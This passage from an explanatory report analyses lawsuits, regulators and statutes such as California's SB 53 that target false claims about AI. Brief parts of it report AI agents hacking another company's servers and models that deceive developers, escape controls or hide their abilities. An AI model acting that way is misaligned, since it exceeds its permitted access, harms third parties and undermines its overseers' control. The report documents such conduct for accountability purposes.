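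A class action would solve this problem by spreading the cost of the expert over all 400 customers, but many contracts require private arbitration and forbid customers to combine their claims. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), where customers had sued over roughly $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced one against small merchants even though proving a single merchant's case would have cost more than the merchant could recover.

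Few people arbitrate over small sums. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found about 25 arbitration disputes a year in which a consumer sought $1,000 or less, across several consumer finance markets such as credit cards and payday loans. By comparison, class settlements in consumer finance made about 32 million people a year eligible for relief.

Lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual demands at once so that the company owes a fee for each. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 such demands. The tactic suits products with millions of users, but a vendor with 400 business customers would face far less pressure.

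Businesses also have weaker rights than consumers. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, covers only purchases for personal, family or household use. A company can still sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, but software contracts often limit damages to the fees paid over the previous year. In the vendor's case, that cap could exclude the cost of bringing back staff, which may be most of the loss. The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern claims made to businesses, so these limits apply to many of the claims that private suits would need to address.

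### Suits by competitors

A competitor may be in a better position to sue than a buyer because it understands the technology, and losing customers to a false claim can cost it far more than any one buyer overpays. The Lanham Act, which buyers cannot use, lets a company sue over a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising if the statement is material and likely to injure the company.

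The evidence a competitor needs depends largely on whether the statement is literally false. Troutman explains that calling a product "AI-powered" when it contains no AI is literally false, so the court can presume that the claim deceived people. For a vaguer word such as "intelligent", the competitor usually needs a consumer survey to show what buyers understood. An accuracy figure is specific enough to be literally false, but the competitor has to prove it wrong. For example, a rival could have tested Workado's AI text detector and compared the result with the advertised 98%.

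The most useful remedy is often a preliminary injunction, which can stop the advertising before trial. Since 2020, federal law has presumed that a competitor who is likely to win would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, which makes one easier to obtain. In Becker's model, an injunction works by reducing the gain from the lie, so it does not depend on a large penalty. If a claim earns $100,000 a month, as in the earlier example, an injunction after three months would limit the gain to $300,000. An injunction also works against a company with too few assets to pay damages.

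Proving injury can be difficult. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay in 2023, alleging that it falsely advertised itself as a "robot lawyer" when it had no license to practice law. A federal judge dismissed the case that November because MillerKing had not shown that it had lost clients or suffered any other concrete harm. Less than a year later, the FTC charged DoNotPay over the same slogan, and it did not have to show that any law firm had lost business.

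A direct rival with records of lost bids would have a stronger case. But in a crowded market it may be hard to tell which competitor would have won the sale, and a company that also exaggerates its AI will hesitate to sue for fear of a countersuit. Troutman reports that competitors are increasingly willing to sue over AI washing but gives no example of a competitor winning an AI case.

Competitors can also complain to the National Advertising Division, which is usually cheaper and faster than suing. The Division cannot award damages or force a company to comply, but it can refer the case to the FTC if the company refuses. Apple changed its advertising without an order, but a start-up that cares less about its standing with regulators could ignore a recommendation.

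### Canada's greenwashing law

Making it easier to sue could also silence honest companies. Canada provides a test of this, although its law concerned environmental claims. In June 2024, Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies to base claims about a product's environmental benefits on an adequate and proper test. Companies also had to support claims about a business or its activities, such as a plan to reach net-zero emissions, using an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law did not define.

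The maximum penalty for a first violation was C$10 million or three times the benefit from the claim, whichever was higher. If nobody could reasonably calculate the benefit, 3% of worldwide revenue replaced the second figure. From June 2025, private parties could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring a case if it was in the public interest, even if they had lost no money.

Companies reacted quickly. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed all content from its website and social media accounts in June 2024, citing uncertainty about the new rules. The Competition Bureau had been investigating the group's advertising since 2023, after a complaint by Greenpeace. In April 2025, the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance. It also decided not to publish a measure comparing its financing for low-carbon energy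 with that for fossil fuels, and said the Competition Act prevented it from disclosing the figures.

These withdrawals are good evidence that the law changed what companies said, but weaker evidence of over-deterrence. Emptying a website may have removed misleading advertisements along with accurate information. The Royal Bank said its method might not have measured its sustainable finance properly, in which case dropping the target was partly what the law intended. The energy measure is a clearer loss, because investors and campaigners had wanted to use it to judge the bank's other claims.

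The private right to sue also cannot fully explain the silence. Pathways deleted its content a year before private parties could sue, although it may have been preparing for that date. The undefined methodology and the size of the penalties probably mattered too. As the earlier model of costly research predicts, a company that cannot tell what evidence will satisfy a court may find it cheaper to say nothing.

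In its November 2025 budget, the government accepted some of these complaints, saying that parts of the law were creating investment uncertainty and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Parliament has since removed the methodology requirement and cut back the private right to bring greenwashing cases. Companies must still have adequate evidence for their environmental claims, and the general ban on misleading advertising remains.

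A law on AI claims could avoid the undefined standard by requiring a company that publishes an accuracy figure to say what it tested and how. It could also allow private suits only by buyers who overpaid and competitors who lost sales. That limit would protect companies from suits by opponents with no financial stake, but it would also exclude people put at risk by a false safety claim if, like the bystanders in the Tesla case, they never bought the product.

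## Investor class actions over AI statements

Shareholders suing Apple over the Siri delay must prove that the company meant to mislead them, which customers who sued over the same delay did not have to do. Many investor suits over AI fail because of this requirement, known as scienter. It does not apply when investors sue over a false prospectus for a public sale of shares.

### More suits, and very large losses

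Plaintiffs filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on a database at Stanford Law School. The 2026 suits made up 13% of "core" filings, which exclude most suits over mergers, but 73% of the market losses that Cornerstone measured.

Each suit covers a class period, the time during which false statements allegedly inflated the share price. Cornerstone's "disclosure dollar loss" is the fall in the company's total market value from the trading day before the class period ends to the trading day after. This loss totaled $385 billion for AI suits in the first half of 2026, out of $529 billion for all suits. Three cases account for roughly $374 billion of the AI total, so the other twelve average about $1 billion each.

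These losses differ from the damages investors can recover. Cornerstone Research warns that the losses reflect all the news that came out at the end of the class period, including news unrelated to the suit. They also count shares whose owners bought before the alleged misstatement and have no claim. Damages cover only the part of a loss that the misstatement caused, which is difficult to calculate. In July 2026, a federal appeals court overturned an order letting investors sue Boeing as a class because their expert had not explained how to measure the inflation in the share price on any given day.

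The "AI-related" category also covers more than false claims about AI. Six of the 15 suits in early 2026 concerned only data centers or hardware. A supplier that exaggerates its orders for AI chips may be lying to investors, but not about what an AI system can do. Other suits in the category accuse a company of hiding the risks of using AI.

### Why Tesla's investors lost

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk had misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe and capable the company's self-driving technology was and when it would be fully autonomous. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024 because the investors had not shown scienter. According to the law firm Buchalter's *Defending AI-washing Claims in the New Enforcement Era* (2026), the judge treated vague praise for the technology as puffery, but not statements that cited specific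 safety statistics.

Musk had described himself as closely involved in the engineering and had made nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares during the class period. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the judge found neither fact showed he knew his statements were false. The federal Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to present facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. An insider's account can supply those facts, but it must be specific. One confidential witness said that everyone at Tesla knew Musk was overstating the technology, and the judge rejected this as unreliable hearsay.

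The investors lost again on appeal, in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The three judges found that the investors had not adequately alleged even that the statements were false. Musk had called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives", but had also said he still had to intervene. Tesla had told users that the system needed a fully attentive driver, so the judges read its safety claims as comparing drivers with the technology to drivers without it. At least four of the eight statements about timing were opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them.

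The judges also thought fraud less likely because Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned. They noted that Musk sold shares after the bad news came out, and that he needed cash to buy Twitter. The ruling is not binding precedent, but the same panel refused to reconsider it (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Tesla has since cited its victory in asking another court to dismiss a second investor suit with "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

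The investors had to show what Musk knew, while the bystanders in the Autopilot case could win without doing so because they sued over a defective design.

The 1995 law's safe harbor shields a company from liability for a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Buchalter cites a case against Vicor in which a court dismissed claims about the company's projections because it had disclosed the risks in substance. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying its AI will work next year than by saying it works today.

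### Precise claims carry more risk

In a 2025 case against General Motors, a Michigan court dismissed claims that the company's Cruise unit had misled investors by calling its cars "fully driverless". It allowed claims over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering standard for cars that need no human driver under set conditions. In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) attribute the different outcomes to the court's difficulty in judging technical criteria so early in a case. Buchalter instead points to contrary data from former executives. If Pao and colleagues are right, technical language is legally risky even when it is accurate.

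The software company GitLab won dismissal of a similar suit partly because it had repeatedly used phrases such as "we believe" and "we think". Three former employees alleged that its AI fell short, but none identified a feature that had underperformed. A company can easily add "we believe" to a claim, and the phrase gives investors no new information. It is not a complete defense, since a company can still be liable for an opinion it does not hold, or for leaving out facts that undercut it. But Pao and colleagues, who work at a firm that defends companies, expect businesses to move toward broader, less precise descriptions of their AI. That would be a form of over-deterrence, since investors would lose the statements that are easiest to check.

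Vague wording doesn't always protect a company. The lender Upstart said its AI model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. An Ohio court held that investors could sue over both statements, partly because the complaint alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages", according to *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* by Christie and Manningham (2026), who represent investors in such suits. A comparison of loan defaults could test the "significant advantage" claim, even though it sounds like puffery, because Upstart had named what its model was better than.

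### What Apple's shareholders have to prove

South Korea's National Pension Service leads the suit on behalf of people who bought Apple shares between May 3, 2024, and May 1, 2025 (Firstpost). In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm for the shareholders. Apple argued that nothing showed it knew, when it presented the new Siri in June 2024, that the features would take longer than expected (9to5Mac). The latest reports mention no ruling.

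The shareholders suing Apple need evidence of what its managers knew on a particular day, while the phone buyers could point to a missing feature. Losses are also harder to prove, because the shareholders' suit also accuses Apple of misrepresenting its compliance with a court order on app store commissions, and news about that order came out during the class period. Apple calls it a "massive and unsupported leap" to blame fraud for the temporary drops in its share price.

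### What a suit costs the company

Securities class actions as a whole are dismissed more often than they are settled. Brien, De Jarnette and French, in *Securities Class Action Trends*, report 56 dismissals and 39 settlements in the first half of 2026. These figures imply that about 59% of resolved cases were dismissed, although they come from two different consulting firms, which may define cases differently.

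The median settlement was $20 million and the average was $56.4 million. In the typical case under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, investors recovered 5.4% of their estimated losses. The median time to settlement was 3.7 years.

If 41% of suits end in a $20 million settlement, a suit costs a company about $8.2 million on average, before legal fees. For a listed company that gained $5 million from a false claim, the expected cost would cancel the gain only if the chance of being sued were at least 61%. That threshold falls to 22% if we use the average settlement, which a few very large cases push up. Cornerstone Research estimates that 4.4% of companies on the main US exchanges will face a securities class action of any kind in 2026. Companies that lie are presumably sued more often, but nobody has measured by how much.

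### Liability for a false prospectus

Section 11 makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for any material misstatement in its registration statement, including the prospectus, even if it was an honest mistake.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those made in connection with trading in securities | Those in the registration statement |
| Must investors prove scienter? | Yes | No |
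| Who may have to pay | Whoever made the statement | The company, its directors and the underwriters, among others |
| Most an investor can recover | The loss that the misstatement caused | The fall below the offering price |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | Yes | Not in an initial public offering |

Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated the statements with reasonable care, but the company cannot. A bank therefore has good reason to ask a vendor for the logs behind its 90% resolution rate before the offering. If the bank asks, Section 11 can stop a false claim before anyone relies on it. Buchalter advises companies preparing to go public to review their AI claims as rigorously as a financial audit.

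Two cases show how these claims can survive. GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, said in its offering documents that it used AI. Witnesses said that the work described as AI involved manual computation, and a New York court let the Section 11 claims proceed. Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, told investors that its pricing algorithm could adjust quickly to changing markets. Investors alleged that it could not and that people did much of the work. Christie and Manningham report that a court found the investors had adequately alleged that the statements were false.

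GigaCloud settled for $2.75 million, far less than the 2025 median of $32.5 million for cases brought only under Section 11. That median was three times the previous year's. But Section 11 claims have been rare in AI suits so far. Only one of the 15 suits filed in the first half of 2026 included one, since the law applies only to registered offerings and not to the private funding rounds in which start-ups such as Nate raised their money.

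### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, which made it liable under Section 11 for what its registration statement told investors about capability and safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" and gives its public benefit purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors would struggle to prove such aims false. The filing also states that an independent trust generally has the authority to elect and remove directors who will form a majority of the board, a factual claim that anyone can check against the company's charter.

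A prospectus can also mislead by understating a danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures (Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). To show a material misstatement, investors would need to identify a specific fact that the filing got wrong or left out, not just disagree with its emphasis.

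Warning investors that something might happen gives a company less protection if it already has. In May 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the clothing company Gap, which was accused of misleading investors by warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. The judges reasoned that retailers misjudge demand all the time, but they distinguished such everyday risks from specific events. An AI developer could not easily rely on that reasoning if it warned that a model might escape from a test environment after one already had.

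Anthropic's early share prices illustrate the cap on Section 11 damages. It sold shares at $83. They traded as high as $115, then fell to $76 on November 24, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). If, hypothetically, investors had proved a material misstatement that day, someone who had bought at $115 and sold at $76 would have lost $39 a share but could have recovered at most $7 under Section 11, the difference between $83 and $76. To recover the rest, they would have needed to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. By December 4, the shares stood about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so investors who still held them had no damages to claim under Section 11.

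The offering and a private placement together raised $119.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). Section 11 protects only investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement, so it excludes those who bought in the private placement. Tracing becomes harder once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares in the same market.

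### What happened when suits became harder

In *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), Justin Hopkins used a court ruling as a natural experiment. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled in a case against Silicon Graphics that investors must allege facts showing "deliberate recklessness". This made class actions harder to bring in those states, while the law elsewhere stayed the same. Hopkins found that companies there became more likely to misreport their accounts than companies in other regions, which suggests that the threat of a suit had been restraining them. The Ninth Circuit applied the same standard to Tesla in 2025.

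This study provides some of the most direct evidence that private suits deter false statements, but the dot-com boom may have affected its findings. The ruling came near the boom's peak, and the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley, where technology companies had unusual reasons to inflate their results in those years. Comparing the circuit with other regions may not remove that effect completely. The study also concerns accounting, where false statements are probably easier to detect than false AI claims.

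### Private suits or public regulators

In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared 49 countries to find out whether investors' own right to sue or a regulator protects them better. They scored each country's rules on share offerings by what companies had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses caused by a misleading prospectus, and what powers the regulator had. Stock markets were more developed where disclosure and liability rules were stronger, while the regulator's powers seemed to matter little.

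In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), Howell Jackson and Mark Roe challenged the last finding. They measured regulators' budgets and staffing rather than their legal powers, because a regulator can have strong powers and no staff to use them. By that measure, public enforcement was about as important as disclosure rules and more important than private liability in explaining how well markets developed.

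Jackson and Roe probably have the better measure of enforcement, since regulators do not always use their powers, as Texas's settlement with Pieces showed. But large financial markets can afford larger regulators, so regulators' budgets may partly be a result of market development. Both studies measure the health of stock markets rather than how often companies lie, so they can't show whether more private suits would make up for the decline in the SEC's caseload. The two sides agree that mandatory disclosure matters.

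### Shareholders and insurers pay

A common objection to these suits is that shareholders end up paying themselves. Suppose a company settles for $20 million and the lawyers take $5 million. A pension fund that owns 1% of the company bears $200,000 of the cost. If the fund also made 1% of the purchases the settlement covers, it receives $150,000, so it is $50,000 worse off. John Coffee's *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006) makes this circularity argument and proposes making the responsible insiders pay more of the settlement.

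The company's insurer often pays much of the settlement. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but typically only after a final court ruling has established it, which gives executives another reason to settle. Insurers could in principle charge dishonest companies more or insist on better checks. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

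The objection is strong against class actions as compensation, but a payment to the wrong people can still deter if it hurts whoever decided to lie. It usually doesn't, because executives rarely contribute their own money to settlements and few cases reach a verdict. One exception came in March 2026, when a jury found Musk personally liable for misleading investors about the number of fake accounts on Twitter.

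Circularity matters less when the lie is in a prospectus. In an offering, the company itself receives the inflated price, whereas in ordinary trading investors buy from one another. A settlement therefore takes back part of what the company gained by overstating its AI. The founders and early investors who owned the company before the offering bear part of the settlement's cost.

### Lawyers look for falling prices

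Pao and colleagues note that when a company's share price falls, investors' lawyers look for gaps between what it promised and what it delivered. In the first half of 2026, the median fall at the end of a class period was 23%, the largest in 14 years. Li found far smaller and more gradual declines after companies talked up AI. Such declines are unlikely to attract a lawyer, which means that much of the exaggeration researchers have measured would never lead to a suit.

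An honest company can also be sued after its share price falls suddenly. Like false whistleblower reports, these suits weaken deterrence because they reduce the protection a company gets from being honest. The high dismissal rate limits this problem, because lawyers who are paid only when they win have reason to avoid weak cases.

False safety claims may go unnoticed the longest, since an untested product can perform well until something goes wrong. Claims about Cruise's driverless cars drew much more scrutiny after one of the cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her in October 2023.

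## California's SB 53 and the duty to publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, so that people can catch false safety claims before an accident exposes them. It also bans developers from lying about that risk, but the fine is so small that the law depends heavily on what other people do with the published statements.

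### What developers must disclose

The law covers frontier models, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds if one does. It must follow that framework, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

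Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must report on incidents each year, using only anonymized and combined information.

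The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks either. The state doesn't have to prove scienter, but the law exempts statements that turn out to be wrong if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

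SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Workado's claim that its text detector was 98% accurate would fall far outside the ban, as would most of the false claims that the FTC and SEC have punished.

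### Which employees can report

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), but the law offers no bounty for reporting.

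These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another department who sees a falsified test would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees can safely report, so it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

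### A fine of at most $1 million

A violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Buyers, competitors and investors cannot sue under the false-statement ban. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so the law forbids them to lie about catastrophic risk but sets no fine if they do.

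Suppose a false safety statement earns a developer $5 million. If the chance of a sanction is 5%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $50,000. Even if the fine were certain, the developer would keep $4 million. A single fine of that size therefore cannot deter a lie worth more than $1 million, however good the state becomes at catching liars.

The state could seek several fines if a developer made several false statements, but the law doesn't specify how to count them. The table shows how many maximum fines it would take to cancel the gain.

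| Gain from the lie | Fines needed if p is 100% | If p is 12% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| $5 million | 5 | 42 | 100 |
| $50 million | 50 | 417 | 1,000 |

A developer that repeated one false assurance in its framework and three model reports might face four fines but is very unlikely to face a thousand. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a false assurance that added one day's revenue would bring in more than the maximum fine for one violation.

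A low cap on fines is an odd choice for large frontier developers. They can usually pay a high fine, unlike the start-ups in most AI cases, so a high fine would deter them better than almost anyone else who makes false claims about AI.

The legislature had already softened other parts of the bill to reduce opposition. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement that developers undergo independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

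### How a published statement can cost more than the fine

SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a false statement in a safety framework can also lead to a case under consumer or securities law. There is a precedent in privacy policies, which California has required commercial websites to post since 2004. The FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy promise as deception. Facebook settled such charges in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. That penalty came only after a second offence, but it shows that breaking a published promise can cost a company far more than the law requiring publication would suggest.

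A published statement has a date and fixed wording, which makes it harder for a company to deny what it claimed. It can also help investors prove scienter if internal documents from the same week contradict it. State agencies can use published statements too. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has already filed a complaint against OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In Hawaii, a private plaintiff has asked a court to pause OpenAI's products until the company implements, among other things, the safety framework it published (Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). A court may well reject that request, but the plaintiff could not have made it if OpenAI had kept the framework private.

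Publication can also raise the expected reputational cost of lying. Suppose a false assurance brings in $50 million, and exposure would cost the developer $200 million in lost business. If outsiders detect the lie 10% of the time, the expected loss is $20 million and lying pays. If published documents raise detection to 30%, the expected loss rises to $60 million, which exceeds the gain. Even if every detected lie led to the maximum fine, this would add only $300,000 to the expected loss.

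The $200 million is the weak point in this example. In the UK study of regulatory sanctions, companies lost little reputation over misconduct that harmed third parties, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be third parties. Customers might fear being the next target and leave a developer that lied about preventing cyberattacks, but they have less reason to leave one that exaggerated its precautions against biological weapons if its chatbot still works well.

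### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the company's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

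OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune.

The Midas Project found the apparent violation by comparing OpenAI's published documents, whereas critics of Evolv and accessiBe had to test products or investigate individual customers' experiences. But easier detection did not lead to a quick sanction. In the first vendor example, even perfect detection raised p only to 20%, which would make SB 53's expected fine at most $200,000.

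OpenAI's reply also points to a weakness in letting developers write the rules they must follow. Critics can hold a company to a precise framework more easily than to an ambiguous one, because the company can use the ambiguity as a defense. A developer that learns from this episode might write its next framework more loosely. Having to publish and justify the change would be somewhat embarrassing, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of precision.

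### The hack that fell below the reporting threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the statute's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can therefore hack another company without its developer having to report it to the state.

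Incidents often reveal false claims. If a developer says its test environments are secure, a report that a model escaped from one is direct evidence against the claim. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity to evaluate what companies tell it. The "trust" in the title refers to letting developers design their own precautions. Without incident reports and outside evaluation, the state has little means of verifying what developers say.

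OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it called for a stronger version. One expert told *Fortune* that tougher rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed legislation on independent audits.

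Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said developers that fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. The subpoena can obtain documents that aren't in any published framework. But the investigation concerns a hack rather than the Midas Project's allegation, and neither announcement describes a fine under SB 53.

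### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the work, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Crossing it would be a warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can manage safely.

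METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

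In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This would be a weak case under SB 53 because a speed-up of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, and Anthropic reported its own central estimate. The attorney general could argue that the public version was misleading because it left out how close the company was to its threshold. But an omission that leaves readers poorly informed does not necessarily make a statement false, and Anthropic could reply that it acted in good faith and that its estimate was reasonable.

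METR's findings still reached people who could use them. The Associated Press covered them the same day in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic had just told prospective investors in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's review may have had nothing to do with the change, but Anthropic was now making the statement in a document covered by Section 11.

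Section 11 damages are not capped at $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53. Investors in the earlier example could have recovered $7 a share, so damages on about 143,000 shares would equal that fine. A large institution can own many times that number of shares.

SB 53 did not require this review. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can truthfully answer that it used none. The law also did not require Anthropic to reveal as much as it did, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. A developer that publishes the minimum gives evaluators less to criticize, so relying on voluntary detail can put the more open company at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to report the same measure of acceleration would remove that disadvantage.

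### Larger fines in Europe

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing.

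The EU AI Act covers a wider range of general-purpose models than SB 53 does. Their providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Much of the detailed documentation goes to regulators rather than the public, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies that supply misleading information.

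The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the three laws for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $50,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $150,000 |
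| EU AI Act | $300 million | $15 million |

The maximum EU fine would cancel a $50 million gain only if p were at least about 17%. That is above the earlier rough range for p, and the Commission might never impose the maximum. But the EU fine can become a deterrent if detection improves, while SB 53's is too small even with perfect detection.

### What listed companies tell their investors

Most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model, but those listed in the United States must still describe their material risks in an annual report called a 10-K. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies mostly wrote about legal and competitive risks, though more began to mention cyberattacks, fraud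 and the technical limits of AI. Many passages were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

Some of that growth follows the spread of AI after ChatGPT. Companies also have a legal reason to add warnings, which helped Tesla defeat its investors' suit. A warning that AI "may produce inaccurate results" is easy to add and may help in court, but it won't help anyone discover that a product resolves 50% of queries instead of 90%.

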